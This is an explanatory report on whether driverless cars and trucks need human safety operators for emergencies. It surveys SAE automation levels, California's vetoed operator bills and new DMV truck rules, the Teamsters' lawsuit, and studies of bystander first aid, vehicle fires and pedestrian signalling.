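# Human safety operators in driverless vehicles and the handling of emergencies

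## What safety operators do, and which emergencies are in question

A safety operator is a trained person who rides in an automated vehicle, watches it drive and can take over. Companies that develop self-driving cars and trucks put operators behind the wheel during road tests and aim to remove them once they trust the vehicle. Robotaxis in fifteen American cities already carry passengers with no employee on board, and some freight trucks in Texas run with nobody in the cab. Unions, truckers' groups and some legislators want to keep a trained person in the vehicle, and some of them support bills that would require this.

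Their case rests on emergencies, a loose term. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services. For a vehicle on the road, this includes a tyre or brake failure, automation that breaks down or misreads what is in front of it, and a collision, whether the vehicle hits someone or another driver hits it. It also includes emergencies that the vehicle comes upon but did not cause, such as a fire.

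### Level 4 and the minimal risk condition

Regulators and companies take most of their vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineers' association. *Taxonomy and Definitions* defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that does all of the driving while switched on. This includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticed with lights, signals and horn. Real systems do not always do all of this. Trucks now hauling freight between Dallas and Houston cannot sound their own horns, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

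SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the step from 3 to 4 matters most for emergencies. At Level 2, a person watches the road the whole time and corrects the system. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but it can signal a person in the driver's seat to take over when something goes wrong, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person gets ready. A Level 4 system drives and brings itself to a safe stop without human help, but only in the conditions its maker designed it for, such as certain roads, weather or hours of the day. Anyone in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep. A Level 5 system does the same without limits on conditions.

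The technical name for the safe stop is the minimal risk condition. SAE International defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes it more plainly as where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped, and rightly calls the term ambiguous. Depending on the fault and the road, a vehicle may pull onto the shoulder, return to its depot, or stop in its lane. Even a truck stopped in a live lane with its unlit side facing traffic can meet the definition, if its system could do no better. As a last resort, some vehicles have a separate function that brakes them to a halt wherever they are if the computers fail completely, or if the backup power fails after the main supply. SAE International does not count this as a minimal risk condition.

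So a Level 4 vehicle is defined as one that needs no person to drive it. The maker assigns the level according to what it intends the system to do, and SAE International concedes that no complete set of tests could verify the label. Putting a test driver in the seat doesn't lower the level. A safety operator in a Level 4 truck is there in case the system fails to perform as designed. How often that happens and whether the operator then helps are empirical questions.

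### The people involved and the controls they have

Torc, a truck-automation company owned by Daimler Truck, described a full test crew in *Innovating Safety and Efficiency* (2021). The safety driver sits in the driver's seat with the wheel and pedals within reach, oversees the system, and takes over when necessary. The driver may do no other job while the truck is moving. A second crew member, the "safety conductor", runs the test. The conductor watches the driver's performance, pauses or stops the run, makes sure someone records what happened, handles outside communication, and carries out assigned duties under the company's incident and emergency plan. Torc splits the roles so that the driver has nothing else to think about.

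California's draft likewise requires the test driver to sit in the driver's seat, hold the right class of licence, supervise the system and be able to take over immediately. The handover may still take time, because SAE International allows a Level 4 system to delay it when a sudden one would be dangerous. For example, a car halfway round a tight bend may release the steering gradually, and a vehicle in a close-packed high-speed convoy may first move out of the line.

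A safety monitor in the passenger seat has far fewer controls, normally just some kind of stop button and no wheel or pedals. SAE International describes an equivalent for vehicles with no driving controls, an emergency stop lever for passengers. When someone pulls it, the automated system itself stops the vehicle, on the shoulder if one is available and otherwise in the vehicle's path. A monitor with only such a control can end a trip but cannot steer around a hazard.

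"Observer" is an even vaguer term. It usually means a person who watches and has no duty to drive, but the job title doesn't specify which controls that person can reach. Aurora, the largest developer of driverless trucks in Texas, carried observers at the request of the truck maker PACCAR because the vehicles contained prototype parts, Trucking Dive reported. In its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora promised a new fleet, based on a different manufacturer's truck, that would run without this "partner-requested observer". "Driverless" therefore means that no person on board is responsible for driving, and a company's count of driverless miles can include miles with somebody in the cab.

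Other people help from a distance. In remote assistance, staff send the vehicle advice or confirmation while the automated system keeps driving. In an example from SAE International, a vehicle stops for a large object in its lane, and an assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to go on. Under California's draft, an assistant can also tell a vehicle to bring itself to a safe stop. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes in real time, and in California that person needs a licence for that type of vehicle. Fleet offices also have duties that involve no driving, such as responding to breakdowns and answering to police and firefighters. The California draft also lets emergency officials name an area that a company must direct its whole fleet to leave or avoid.

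The last group is the crews who drive to the vehicle, mostly mechanics and tow operators. They can do nearly anything a stopped truck needs, but only once they arrive with their tools.

### Takeover and scene work

In a takeover, control passes from the automated system to a person, either because the system asks for it or because the person decides to take it. A disengagement occurs when either of them switches off automated driving during a trip. A takeover happens while the vehicle is moving and has to succeed within seconds. A truck at 65 miles an hour covers about 29 metres a second, so it travels 145 metres before an operator who needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and act has done so. Only someone who is already at a set of driving controls and paying attention can take over in time.

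Scene work is everything a person does outside the driving task once the vehicle has stopped after a crash or breakdown: warning traffic, calling for help, giving aid, putting out a small fire, and talking to responders. It takes minutes, sometimes far longer. The federal rule for stopped trucks gives an idea of the pace. It comes from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) requires the driver of a truck stopped on a road or its shoulder to switch on the hazard flashers, then put out warning devices as soon as possible and within ten minutes at most. The driver needs three reflective triangles or at least six fusees (burning flares).

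Taking over the driving and helping after a crash require different people, or at least different qualities in the same person. An observer with no pedals cannot take over but can carry a warning triangle down the shoulder. An excellent test driver may avoid nine crashes and be too badly injured in the tenth to help anyone. Evidence about one job is also of little use in judging the other. If experiments showed that people take over badly, a union could still argue for keeping someone on board to deal with what follows a crash. Proof that drivers are valuable at crash scenes would not show that they can take over quickly.

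### A burst tyre at night

Suppose a loaded Level 4 truck is on a motorway at two in the morning when a front tyre bursts. SAE International uses a burst tyre to illustrate Level 3, where the person in the seat feels the vehicle pull to one side and takes over, whether or not the system has prompted them to. Its nearest Level 4 example is a sticking brake. The system detects the pull and corrects the steering, and the vehicle limps on until it can stop. If the truck reaches the shoulder, the work then proceeds roughly as follows, with times that are only indicative apart from the ten-minute limit.

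| What must happen | When | With a safety operator on board | With nobody on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the truck straight and slow it | First seconds | Automated system, or the operator after a takeover | Automated system |
| Reach the shoulder and stop | Within a minute or so | Automated system or operator | Automated system |
| Switch on hazard flashers | At once | Automated system or operator | Automated system |
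| Warn approaching traffic | Within ten minutes | Operator sets out triangles or flares | Lights on the truck itself |
| Check for smoke, for rubber in the traffic lanes, for anyone hurt | First minutes | Operator, on foot | Remote staff, as far as cameras and sensors reach |
| Report the stop and call for help | First minutes | Operator or remote staff | Automated alert, then remote staff |
| Put out a small fire or give first aid, if needed | First minutes | Operator | Nobody, until a passer-by or a responder arrives |
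| Answer police questions | When they arrive | Operator | Remote staff, over a voice link |
| Change the tyre or tow the truck | An hour or more | Road crew | Road crew |

In the first two rows, an operator helps only by handling the truck better than the automated system would, and a takeover at the wrong moment could make things worse. The last row is usually the same with or without an operator, since truckers seldom change a heavy tyre alone on a dark shoulder. Most of the middle rows have some substitute, good or bad, for a person on the spot. To warn traffic, Level 4 trucks can use a flashing amber beacon mounted high on the cab, which FMCSA now accepts in place of triangles and flares. In the fire and injury row, the truck has no substitute for a person. A burst tyre usually hurts nobody and starts no fire, so how much that row matters depends on how often fires and injuries happen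 and what people actually do when they occur.

A monitor or observer could fill almost every place in the operator's column from the moment the truck stops.

### Who runs without people at the end of 2026

Robotaxis are far ahead of trucks. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that dominates the American market, operates in 15 US cities, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* reports that Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid driverless trips a week. In May 2024 it provided about 50,000, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which cites TechCrunch. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, based on data from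 the state's regulator. Waymo says little about the size of its fleet, but Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates, cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, add up to more than 3,600 cars.

Driverless trucks still number in the dozens, or perhaps by now the low hundreds. Aurora told FMCSA in the spring that it owned 109 heavy trucks, but that is not a count of trucks running driverless. The Wall Street Journal put the fleet at 30 this autumn, according to Financial Express, and Aurora reported more than 500,000 driverless miles since its commercial launch. It expects to have 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of the year. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reported that a little over 20 new ones were built and waiting in late October, and that output was due to reach 20 a week in early December. The target of 200 looks hard to reach unless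 Aurora added many trucks in November.

Its competitor Kodiak had ten trucks working with nobody on board for Atlas Energy Solutions in late 2025, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Kodiak has kept a person in the cab for longer on its long-distance routes. Over four years it delivered more than 1,300 automated loads for IKEA with a "safety observer" aboard, and Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* reports that it will soon carry IKEA's loads without one. California had kept heavy automated trucks off its roads, but it changed its rules on 28 April 2026. Manufacturers may now apply for permits, first to test such trucks there and then to deploy them, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

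## The argument for keeping a person on board

Supporters of a human-operator rule usually make their case in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Vehicles on public roads meet emergencies that call for acts the automated system cannot perform.
2. A trained person on board can perform those acts in time.
3. No device on the vehicle, and nobody at a distance, can do them nearly as well.
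4. The harm a person prevents is worth the cost of putting one in every vehicle.

If all four hold, the law should require a person on board. Supporters argue for the first two and mostly take the others for granted. The first three are empirical and may hold for one kind of emergency but not another. The fourth depends partly on facts about the amount of harm and the cost, but it also depends on what a rescued driver is worth and who should pay, which data can't settle.

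### California's two bills

The fullest version of the argument comes from California, where the legislature twice passed an operator requirement and Governor Gavin Newsom twice vetoed it. Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry introduced the first bill, AB 316, in January 2023. It would have barred automated vehicles of 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) or more from public roads unless a "human safety operator" was physically present. The state Senate approved it 36 to 2 and the Assembly 69 to 4, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. A nearly identical bill, AB 2286, passed the Assembly 70 to 1 the following year, according to Transport Topics' *California Gov. Newsom Again Vetoes Autonomous Truck Bill*.

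According to the committee analysis *AB 316* (Assembly Committee on Transportation, 2023), the operator is a person "trained in operating and shutting off the vehicle" who also meets every federal and state qualification for driving that type of vehicle. The definition does not mention first aid, firefighting or warning traffic, so the only training the bill guaranteed beyond the requirements of a truck licence was in operating and shutting off the vehicle. Aguiar-Curry's stated purpose was wider, to have a human on hand for "unanticipated driving situations and emergencies".

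Most of her evidence that such situations arise came from robotaxis in San Francisco. In a January 2023 letter, the county's transportation authority described 911 calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic lanes for minutes or hours. City officials also wrote to the state's utilities commission about 92 incidents over seven months, according to a League of California Cities letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2286* (2024). The California Labor Federation, a co-sponsor of AB 316, argued that trucks would be far worse, because firefighters can push a stalled car aside but not an 80,000-pound truck, and a truck that braked hard for no reason on a freeway could cause a pile-up. The federation also wanted someone on board who could take control back from hackers.

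Stalled vehicles are a good argument for keeping an operator on board, because most doubts about whether people can take over in time do not apply to them. Driving a stuck truck out of the way requires a licence and a steering wheel, but not quick reflexes.

Truck drivers must carry fire extinguishers, and the committee's staff also warned that removing drivers could take "hundreds of thousands of individuals" off California's roads who might help put out fires. Their analysis cited 212,500 vehicle fires across the United States in 2018, with 560 deaths. Those figures cover all vehicles, not just trucks, and the staff did not estimate how often truckers put out fires. The headcount also looks high, since California has a little over 130,000 truck drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says* (2026).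 The basic point is still sound, because a driverless truck can carry an extinguisher but somebody else has to stop and use it. Studies of crash scenes can show how often people do this and how well it works.

The Labor Federation's last argument extended beyond the truck's own emergencies. It wrote that human drivers have "compassion and solidarity", which technology can never replicate and which lead them to risk their lives for others. Truckers do sometimes act this way. Overdrive's news round-up *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks* (2026) reported that Wade Dickinson pulled a fellow trucker from a wrecked sleeper cab and gave him aid.

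In this argument, every truck driver is a possible rescuer at other people's crashes, so better driving software doesn't answer it. How much a driver adds depends on who else is there. Other motorists may also stop on a busy road, but there may be nobody else on an empty interstate at three in the morning.

AB 2286 allowed for the operator requirement to be lifted later. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had to report to the legislature by 2030, or five years after testing began, and recommend whether to keep, change or drop the requirement. The legislature would then hold a hearing. The DMV could permit commercial use without operators only if the legislature and the governor expressly authorised it, and no sooner than a year after the hearing. The committee's staff thought the underlying question was whether to trust the DMV with this decision.

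### What a driver owes after a crash

Ordinary traffic law gives supporters some support, because it already assigns the driver duties at the scene of a crash. Under a typical statute, Florida's *Duty to give information and render aid* (2024), a driver in a crash that injures someone or damages an attended vehicle or other property must give a name, address and registration number, and show a licence on request. The driver must also "render to any person injured in the crash reasonable assistance", which includes taking the person to a doctor or arranging for someone else to do so. If nobody at the scene is in a condition to receive the information and no officer is present, the driver must report the crash to the police. Other sections of the code require the driver to stop.

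Florida then lifts these duties when nobody drives. The section "does not apply to a fully autonomous vehicle" with its automated system engaged if the owner, or someone acting for the owner, promptly reports the crash to the police, or if the vehicle "has the capability of alerting a law enforcement agency". Under a literal reading, a vehicle with that capability qualifies even if it doesn't send an alert. The Florida Senate's summary of the 2019 bill called this an exemption from duties such as rendering aid.

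Georgia had taken a slightly stricter route in 2017 by requiring that contact with the police actually take place. Under Georgia Code's *Accidents Involving Operation of Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a driver's duties "shall be deemed satisfied" if the vehicle "remains on the scene" and either the vehicle or its operator "promptly contacts a local law enforcement agency" with the required information. Those duties include the hit-and-run law's requirement to give reasonable assistance to the injured. A truck that stays at the scene and promptly gives the police the required information therefore meets that requirement, even if no one helps the injured person.

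Both states made the vehicle or the company responsible for stopping, identifying and reporting, but made no one responsible for giving aid. This is some evidence for the first premise, since the legislators found no way for a vehicle to help an injured person and dropped the duty. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because a driver can probably meet the ordinary duty by arranging an ambulance, and remote staff can telephone for one too.

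Putting a person back in the vehicle would not necessarily restore the duty to give aid. Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024) treats the automated system as the operator "regardless of whether a person is physically present in the vehicle". An observer riding in a Florida truck could help the injured, but this part of the law does not appear to require it. A state that wanted on-board staff to give aid would have to write that duty into law.

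### The opponents' case

The industry's main objection was that regulators should set the standards rather than the legislature. A coalition led by the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that a 2012 law had already given that job to the DMV, working with the highway patrol. The coalition called AB 316 a "one-size-fits all technology ban". In 2024 it complained that legislators were disrupting the process before the DMV had published draft rules for trucks.

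Newsom (2023), in *AB 316 Veto Message*, called the bill "unnecessary" because "existing law provides sufficient authority" to regulate heavy vehicles, including the power to suspend or revoke permits. A year later Newsom (2024), in *AB 2286 Veto Message*, added that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy automated vehicles and that California was the only state still actively prohibiting them. By then the DMV had released draft rules for comment, and the bill's backers had turned down amendments Newsom offered. Neither message mentions fires, injured people or warning triangles. Newsom rejected the requirement for a person on board without disputing that one would be useful in an emergency.

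The committee's staff had reasons to doubt the DMV. In March 2023 they wrote that it had never suspended or revoked a deployment permit over a failure on the road, although driverless cars had blocked streets for hours and one had driven into a construction zone. Within weeks of the first veto, the DMV did suspend the permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, after a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. The staff were not much reassured, because in their account the DMV acted only after it discovered that Cruise had not shown it the whole video.

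The DMV has since become quicker to use its powers. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). That supports Newsom's claim that the regulator has enough authority, though in both cases it acted after the failures.

Opponents also appealed to the trucks' safety record. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, argued in *California Invented the Self Driving Future Now* that only one person had been injured in a crash involving an autonomous truck, and that a human driver who cut in had caused it. It compared this with about 5,700 deaths in 2021 involving trucks driven by people. The comparison is poor because it sets a small number of test trucks against the entire national fleet without dividing by miles.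 Worse, nearly all of those test trucks had a safety driver on board, so their record reflects both the automation and the driver and can't show that the driver is unnecessary.

Under the vetoed bills the automated system would still have done the driving, so it also doesn't help the industry much to point out that these systems don't drink, text or fall asleep. That point counts against the bills only because requiring an operator makes automation less worthwhile financially. Labour makes up roughly 40 per cent of the cost of trucking, according to a study that the committee cited, and drivers have to stop and rest. A company that must pay an operator, and park the truck while the operator sleeps, has much less reason to automate. If driverless trucks turn out to crash less, a rule that keeps them off the road will lead to more deaths. This is the best argument against the bills, but it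 depends on crash data from driverless trucks, and hardly any existed when Newsom vetoed the bills.

The committee's staff compared the operator to an aeroplane's crew, who stay on board as a "fail-safe" despite the automation. The analogy is loose, because a truck in trouble, unlike an airliner, can usually pull over. It fits the minutes after a truck has stopped better than it fits the driving.

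### The argument about jobs

The bills were also meant to protect jobs, as their supporters said openly. The Labor Federation wrote that AB 316 "protects jobs and public safety". The Teamsters, the union that represents many American truck drivers, promised in a press release that AB 2286 would preserve hundreds of thousands of well-paid union jobs and keep the roads safe. Britschgi (2023), writing in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, criticized the unions for this. He describes their motives fairly but does not answer their safety argument, since a union that wants to protect jobs can also be right about the fires.

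Even the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which opposed AB 316, recognized the threat to jobs. It published a study estimating that full adoption of automated trucks could put about 461,000 long-distance drivers' jobs at risk. The study projected that layoffs would come slowly and that drivers would find short-distance work, assuming that short trips were not automated. It also projected 2,400 new jobs in California.

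The two arguments call for different remedies. The employment argument would justify requiring an operator even if all three empirical premises were false, because the operator would have a job whether or not they helped in an emergency. Under AB 2286, the DMV's report had to cover employment as well as safety, and the department could have recommended keeping operators for the sake of jobs alone. If the aim is only to have someone at the scene, a cheaper arrangement might do, such as crews who drive out to stopped vehicles. California took a small step in that direction with SB 1246, which requires local incident technicians from July 2028. If the aim is to protect drivers' livelihoods, retraining or compensation might serve. Newsom separated the two aims in his first veto, when he ordered the state's labour agency to develop recommendations on job losses from automated trucks.

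The arguments are hardest to separate in AB 33, Aguiar-Curry's third attempt. The bill would bar automated vehicles of any size from delivering goods to a home, or to a business for its own use or for retail sale, without a human operator on board. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $25,000. The Senate Committee on Transportation's *AB 33* (2025) describes the bill as both narrower and broader than the vetoed bills. It would let a driverless lorry run between some depots but would stop small delivery vehicles that the DMV already permitted.

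Industry groups noticed that the same car could carry a passenger without an operator but would need one to carry a parcel, and they concluded that safety was not the concern. They have a point, since a passenger may need help after a crash and a parcel does not. The committee's excerpt from the labour federation's letter is almost entirely about companies replacing workers to cut costs. Aguiar-Curry did offer a safety reason, that deliveries would bring many more automated vehicles into neighbourhoods, but more robotaxis would do the same.

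### Other states, cities and truckers' groups

A 2025 Nevada bill, SB 395, would have required a trained human safety operator behind the wheel of every commercial vehicle over 26,000 pounds. It passed the state Senate but failed in the Assembly, according to Hayek (2026) in *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks*. The Teamsters testified for the bill, and Peter Finn, a regional leader of the union, called it "critical to protecting the middle class".

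An earlier California bill, SB 336 of 2019, would have required an employee on every fully automated public transit vehicle until 2025, but it died in committee. SB 915 of 2024, which would have let cities decide whether robotaxi services could operate within their limits, also stalled. Florida bars local governments from imposing any of their own requirements on automated vehicles, so Miami could not require operators.

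The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, opposes the exemption that lets driverless trucks use flashing beacons in place of triangles, and warns that automation will displace drivers. But in comments to the US Department of Transportation, summarised in Land Line's *OOIDA tells regulators to pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle hype* (2025), it mainly demanded proof, through mandatory crash reporting, tests of chosen scenarios and independent review. It argues that no number of ordinary miles can rule out rare and severe crashes. The same reasoning applies to safety operators, because most fleet statistics will not show the value of a person who prevents one disaster in many millions of miles.

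### California's truck rules and the Teamsters' lawsuit

The rules that California's DMV adopted in April 2026 require a safety driver at first and later let the company remove that driver. A manufacturer of heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to run commercially, according to the DMV. At least 200,000 of the million miles must be in California, according to the law firm Covington's "California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment" (2026), so a company can do most of its testing in Texas. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe. OOIDA had asked federal regulators for the same kind of document. Before allowing commercial use, the DMV must find that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define.

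California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* lists only driving and preparing to drive as the test driver's duties. For what happens after a stop, the DMV relies on other measures. Companies must answer emergency responders over a two-way link within 30 seconds, give them access to a manual override and help train them. Driverless heavy trucks may not carry loads hazardous enough to need a warning placard, which limits how bad a fire can get. They must also stay off most local roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less. In effect, the DMV assumes the third premise is false, at least for dealing with police and firefighters. None of these measures provides a way to give first aid or put out a fire before responders arrive.

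Teamsters California, which sued on 5 August 2026, argues publicly for keeping a person on board to handle emergencies. Finn told the Los Angeles Times that automated vehicles "can't deal with unanticipated circumstances", citing blocked emergency responders and a San Francisco blackout that left Waymo cars stuck in the road. William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, replied that human truckers also fall asleep and drive distracted.

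The union's legal claim concerns the economic assessment of the rules. California agencies must carry out a full assessment of any rule whose costs or benefits exceed $50 million in a year. The DMV estimated the cost at $5.8 million and did not do one. Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the union puts direct costs at almost $288 million in the first year, or nearly $576 million with indirect costs. Much of this is money that trucking companies would spend in California on buildings, trucks, technicians and test drivers. The union also argues that the rules could eventually eliminate more than 200,000 driving jobs.

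The Teamsters want an Alameda County judge to set the rules aside and order the assessment. Riggs rejects the claim that the DMV rushed, and the department held three rounds of public comment between April 2025 and February 2026. But the department could have consulted at length and still omitted a required study. If the union wins, the DMV will have to count the costs properly, but the judge will not have to decide whether a truck needs a person on board.

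The DMV issued its first permits for testing heavy trucks, to Aurora and Kodiak, within days of the suit (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). On 22 September Kodiak began hauling perishable goods on a 225-mile route between Fresno and Los Angeles (The Trucker, *Kodiak AI, DTL Transport complete first autonomous trucking deliveries*). Kodiak is still in the first phase of testing and has a safety driver behind the wheel, as AB 316 would have required.

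## Studies of what people do at crash scenes

The California Labor Federation described every trucker as a possible rescuer. Researchers have some evidence on how well rescuers do, but nearly all of it concerns people who happened to be nearby, such as other motorists, residents and relatives of the victim. A safety operator is certain to be at the scene and may have had training, but may also have been in the crash.

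### First aid before the ambulance arrives

Tannvik, Bakke and Wisborg (2012), in *A systematic literature review on first aid provided by laypeople*, reviewed ten studies covering 5,836 injured people. They excluded aid from professionals and from anyone with extensive training. Among people hurt in traffic, 16 per cent received first aid in a Kenyan survey, 41 per cent in a Vietnamese one and 65 per cent in an Iranian one. In an Australian study of deaths only, the figure was 10.7 per cent. The three surveys relied on interviews, so they are open to serious bias. The ten studies differed too much for the reviewers to combine them.

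Bystanders are often present at a crash but don't give first aid. *Fears and Concerns of Bystanders to Help People Injured in Traffic Accidents* cites research in which bystanders reached 85 to 97 per cent of crashes within minutes. They gave first aid in only 11 per cent of cases and just watched in 68 per cent. In an American experiment that Tannvik and colleagues included, students encountered a staged arterial bleed. Almost all of them believed it was real, but only 22 per cent gave first aid. An employee whose job includes helping would probably hesitate less.

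Norwegian bystanders do much better. *Bystander first aid in trauma* (2015) used ambulance crews' records of what bystanders had already done at 330 calls in two counties, covering injuries of all kinds. Bystanders were present at 97 per cent of the calls. This figure is high partly because the study looked at ambulance calls, which somebody at the scene usually makes.

The crews also recorded what each patient had needed. Sixty-three needed someone to control their bleeding, and bystanders had done this correctly for 81 per cent of them. Forty-three needed someone to open their airway, for instance by tilting the head back so that the tongue does not block the throat, and bystanders had done this correctly for 76 per cent. Protection from the cold was the most common need and the simplest. Bystanders had provided it for 62 per cent of the 204 patients who needed it.

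In *Effect and accuracy of emergency dispatch telephone guidance to bystanders in trauma*, Bakke, Steinvik and colleagues (2017) reviewed 311 recorded calls from the same project. Only six patients needed resuscitation, while 23 needed someone to turn them into the recovery position, on their side so that they could breathe.

Estimates of how often bystanders give first aid incorrectly depend heavily on who is judging. In a German laboratory test, 83.7 per cent of untrained participants treated an arterial bleed incorrectly. Austrian ambulance crews who assessed aid given to real patients judged between 0 and 13 per cent of it incorrect, depending on the act and the helper's training. Tannvik and colleagues suggest that busy crews may have been less critical, and that a dressing that fails a strict test may still stop ordinary bleeding. Pressure on a wound can't stop bleeding inside the chest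 or abdomen, which usually needs surgery.

### Whether first aid saves lives

The only study in Tannvik and colleagues' review that measured survival was done in rural Iraq. It reported a 5.8 per cent reduction in mortality among victims who received first aid. The helpers were trained lay people, so they are reasonably comparable to safety operators. However, the study took place in a war zone, and 42 per cent of the injuries were penetrating wounds. First aid is more likely to help with these because they bleed outwards more often than the blunt injuries typical of road crashes.

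*Bystander intervention is associated with reduced early mortality among injury victims* (O'Connor, Driban and colleagues, 2024), a larger and more recent study, followed 2,212 patients at four hospitals in Cameroon. Road crashes cause most serious injuries there, and few patients travel by ambulance. About a fifth of the patients had received some care before arriving, over 90 per cent of it from people with no formal medical training. Patients who had received such care had 86 per cent lower odds of dying in the emergency department, after adjusting for injury severity, income and distance travelled.

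First aid is unlikely to work that well. The registry leaves out everyone who died at the roadside or on the way to hospital. O'Connor and colleagues also warn that information about care before hospital may be missing more often for the most critically injured, and that their study design cannot show cause and effect. *The Status of First Aid and Its Associations with Health Outcomes*, a Vietnamese survey of 413 crash patients, reports that those who received first aid had less pain afterwards and fewer problems with moving and looking after themselves. But people with multiple injuries were less likely to receive first aid, so the two groups probably differed from the start.

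In two studies of road deaths, one Australian and one Swedish, researchers used autopsy, hospital and ambulance records to judge which victims correct first aid might have saved. Their estimates were 4.5 and 1.8 per cent. Most of these victims needed someone to clear their airway or stop external bleeding. If the same shares applied to the roughly 5,700 deaths in American truck crashes in 2021, correct first aid at every scene would have saved about 100 to 260 people.

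That range is of little use for estimating the effect of having no one in the cab. Nearly all of those 5,700 people died in crashes where the truck had a driver, so the estimate measures what better first aid would add to whatever drivers and bystanders already did. A study of only the dead also leaves out anyone a trucker kept alive, and some of those people might die if the cab were empty.

### Putting out fires

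*Vehicle fires in Norwegian road tunnels 2008-2015* (Nævestad, Ranestad and colleagues, 2016) covers 303 cases of fire, or of smoke that could have become one. The driver put the fire out in 19 per cent of cases, other road users in 4 per cent and the fire service in 42 per cent. Nobody recorded how the rest ended. Drivers put out about three in ten of the fires with a recorded outcome.

The figure covers cars as well as trucks, and drivers of heavy vehicles may do worse. Between 2012 and 2015, people took extinguishers from the tunnel's cabinets in 45 cases, only 29 per cent of which involved a heavy vehicle. Trucks and buses, which made up 14 per cent of traffic, were involved in 40 per cent of fires over the whole period. Truck drivers may have used the extinguisher in the cab instead, or their fires may have been too big to tackle.

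Most of these fires hurt nobody. About half of those in heavy vehicles began with a technical fault, and 91 per cent of fires with that cause, across vehicles of all sizes, injured nobody. All eight fatal cases, and ten of the 13 with serious injuries, followed a crash, and the impact rather than the fire may have killed some of the victims. So an operator with an extinguisher would usually save a truck and its load, which matters to the owner but is a weak reason for a law. The exceptions are fires after collisions, when someone may be trapped, and fires in tunnels, where smoke can reach people far from the vehicle. In seven large tunnel fires, 76 people suffered from smoke.

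A person with an extinguisher also has very little time. *Report on fire in heavy goods vehicle in the Oslofjord tunnel* (2018), by Norway's accident investigators, NSIA, describes a truck that caught fire after its engine failed in May 2017. Fire soon engulfed the truck and destroyed it and its load. Two more trucks drove into the tunnel as it was closing, stopped behind the first and also caught fire. NSIA credited the fire service with keeping the loss to one vehicle.

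Tyre and battery fires are even harder to put out. A burning truck tyre holds so much heat that it can reignite after the flames are out, and cooling it may take far more water than a driver carries. The smallest extinguisher that federal rules allow on an ordinary truck is rated for burning liquids and electrical equipment, not for solids such as rubber. An operator might stop a tyre fire if they catch it early, while the tyre is only smoking, but should probably just move people away once it is well alight.

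Lithium-ion batteries burn hot and for a long time, and fire can spread between packs, according to *In Situ Generation of Gel Foam via Heat-Accelerated Calcium Ion Release*. *Accidents involving lithium-ion batteries in non-application stages*, a review of accidents outside normal battery use, advises cooling a leaking battery with water from a distance and wearing breathing protection against toxic gases. An operator with a hand-held extinguisher and no mask can do neither properly. In an electric robotaxi, the operator's useful job would be getting passengers out, which would matter most if the passengers were hurt, very young or unable to open the door.

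### Signals between road users

Drivers and pedestrians seldom sort things out with a wave, a nod or a shout at ordinary crossings, although the ability to do so is another argument for a human driver. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021) watched 701 encounters between drivers and pedestrians at six sites in Leeds, Munich and Athens for *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*. They recorded no use of the horn and two flashes of headlights. Observers could check the driver's hands in 475 cases and saw a gesture in 19 of them, or 4 per cent. About 6 per cent of pedestrians gestured.

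People mostly watched how the vehicle moved. When the researchers questioned pedestrians who had just crossed, about half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. *Agreeing to Cross* (2017) reports somewhat more signalling. Over 90 per cent of pedestrians showed they meant to cross by paying attention to the traffic, usually by looking towards approaching vehicles. They nodded or gestured by hand in 15 per cent of cases, often to thank the driver or let the driver go first.

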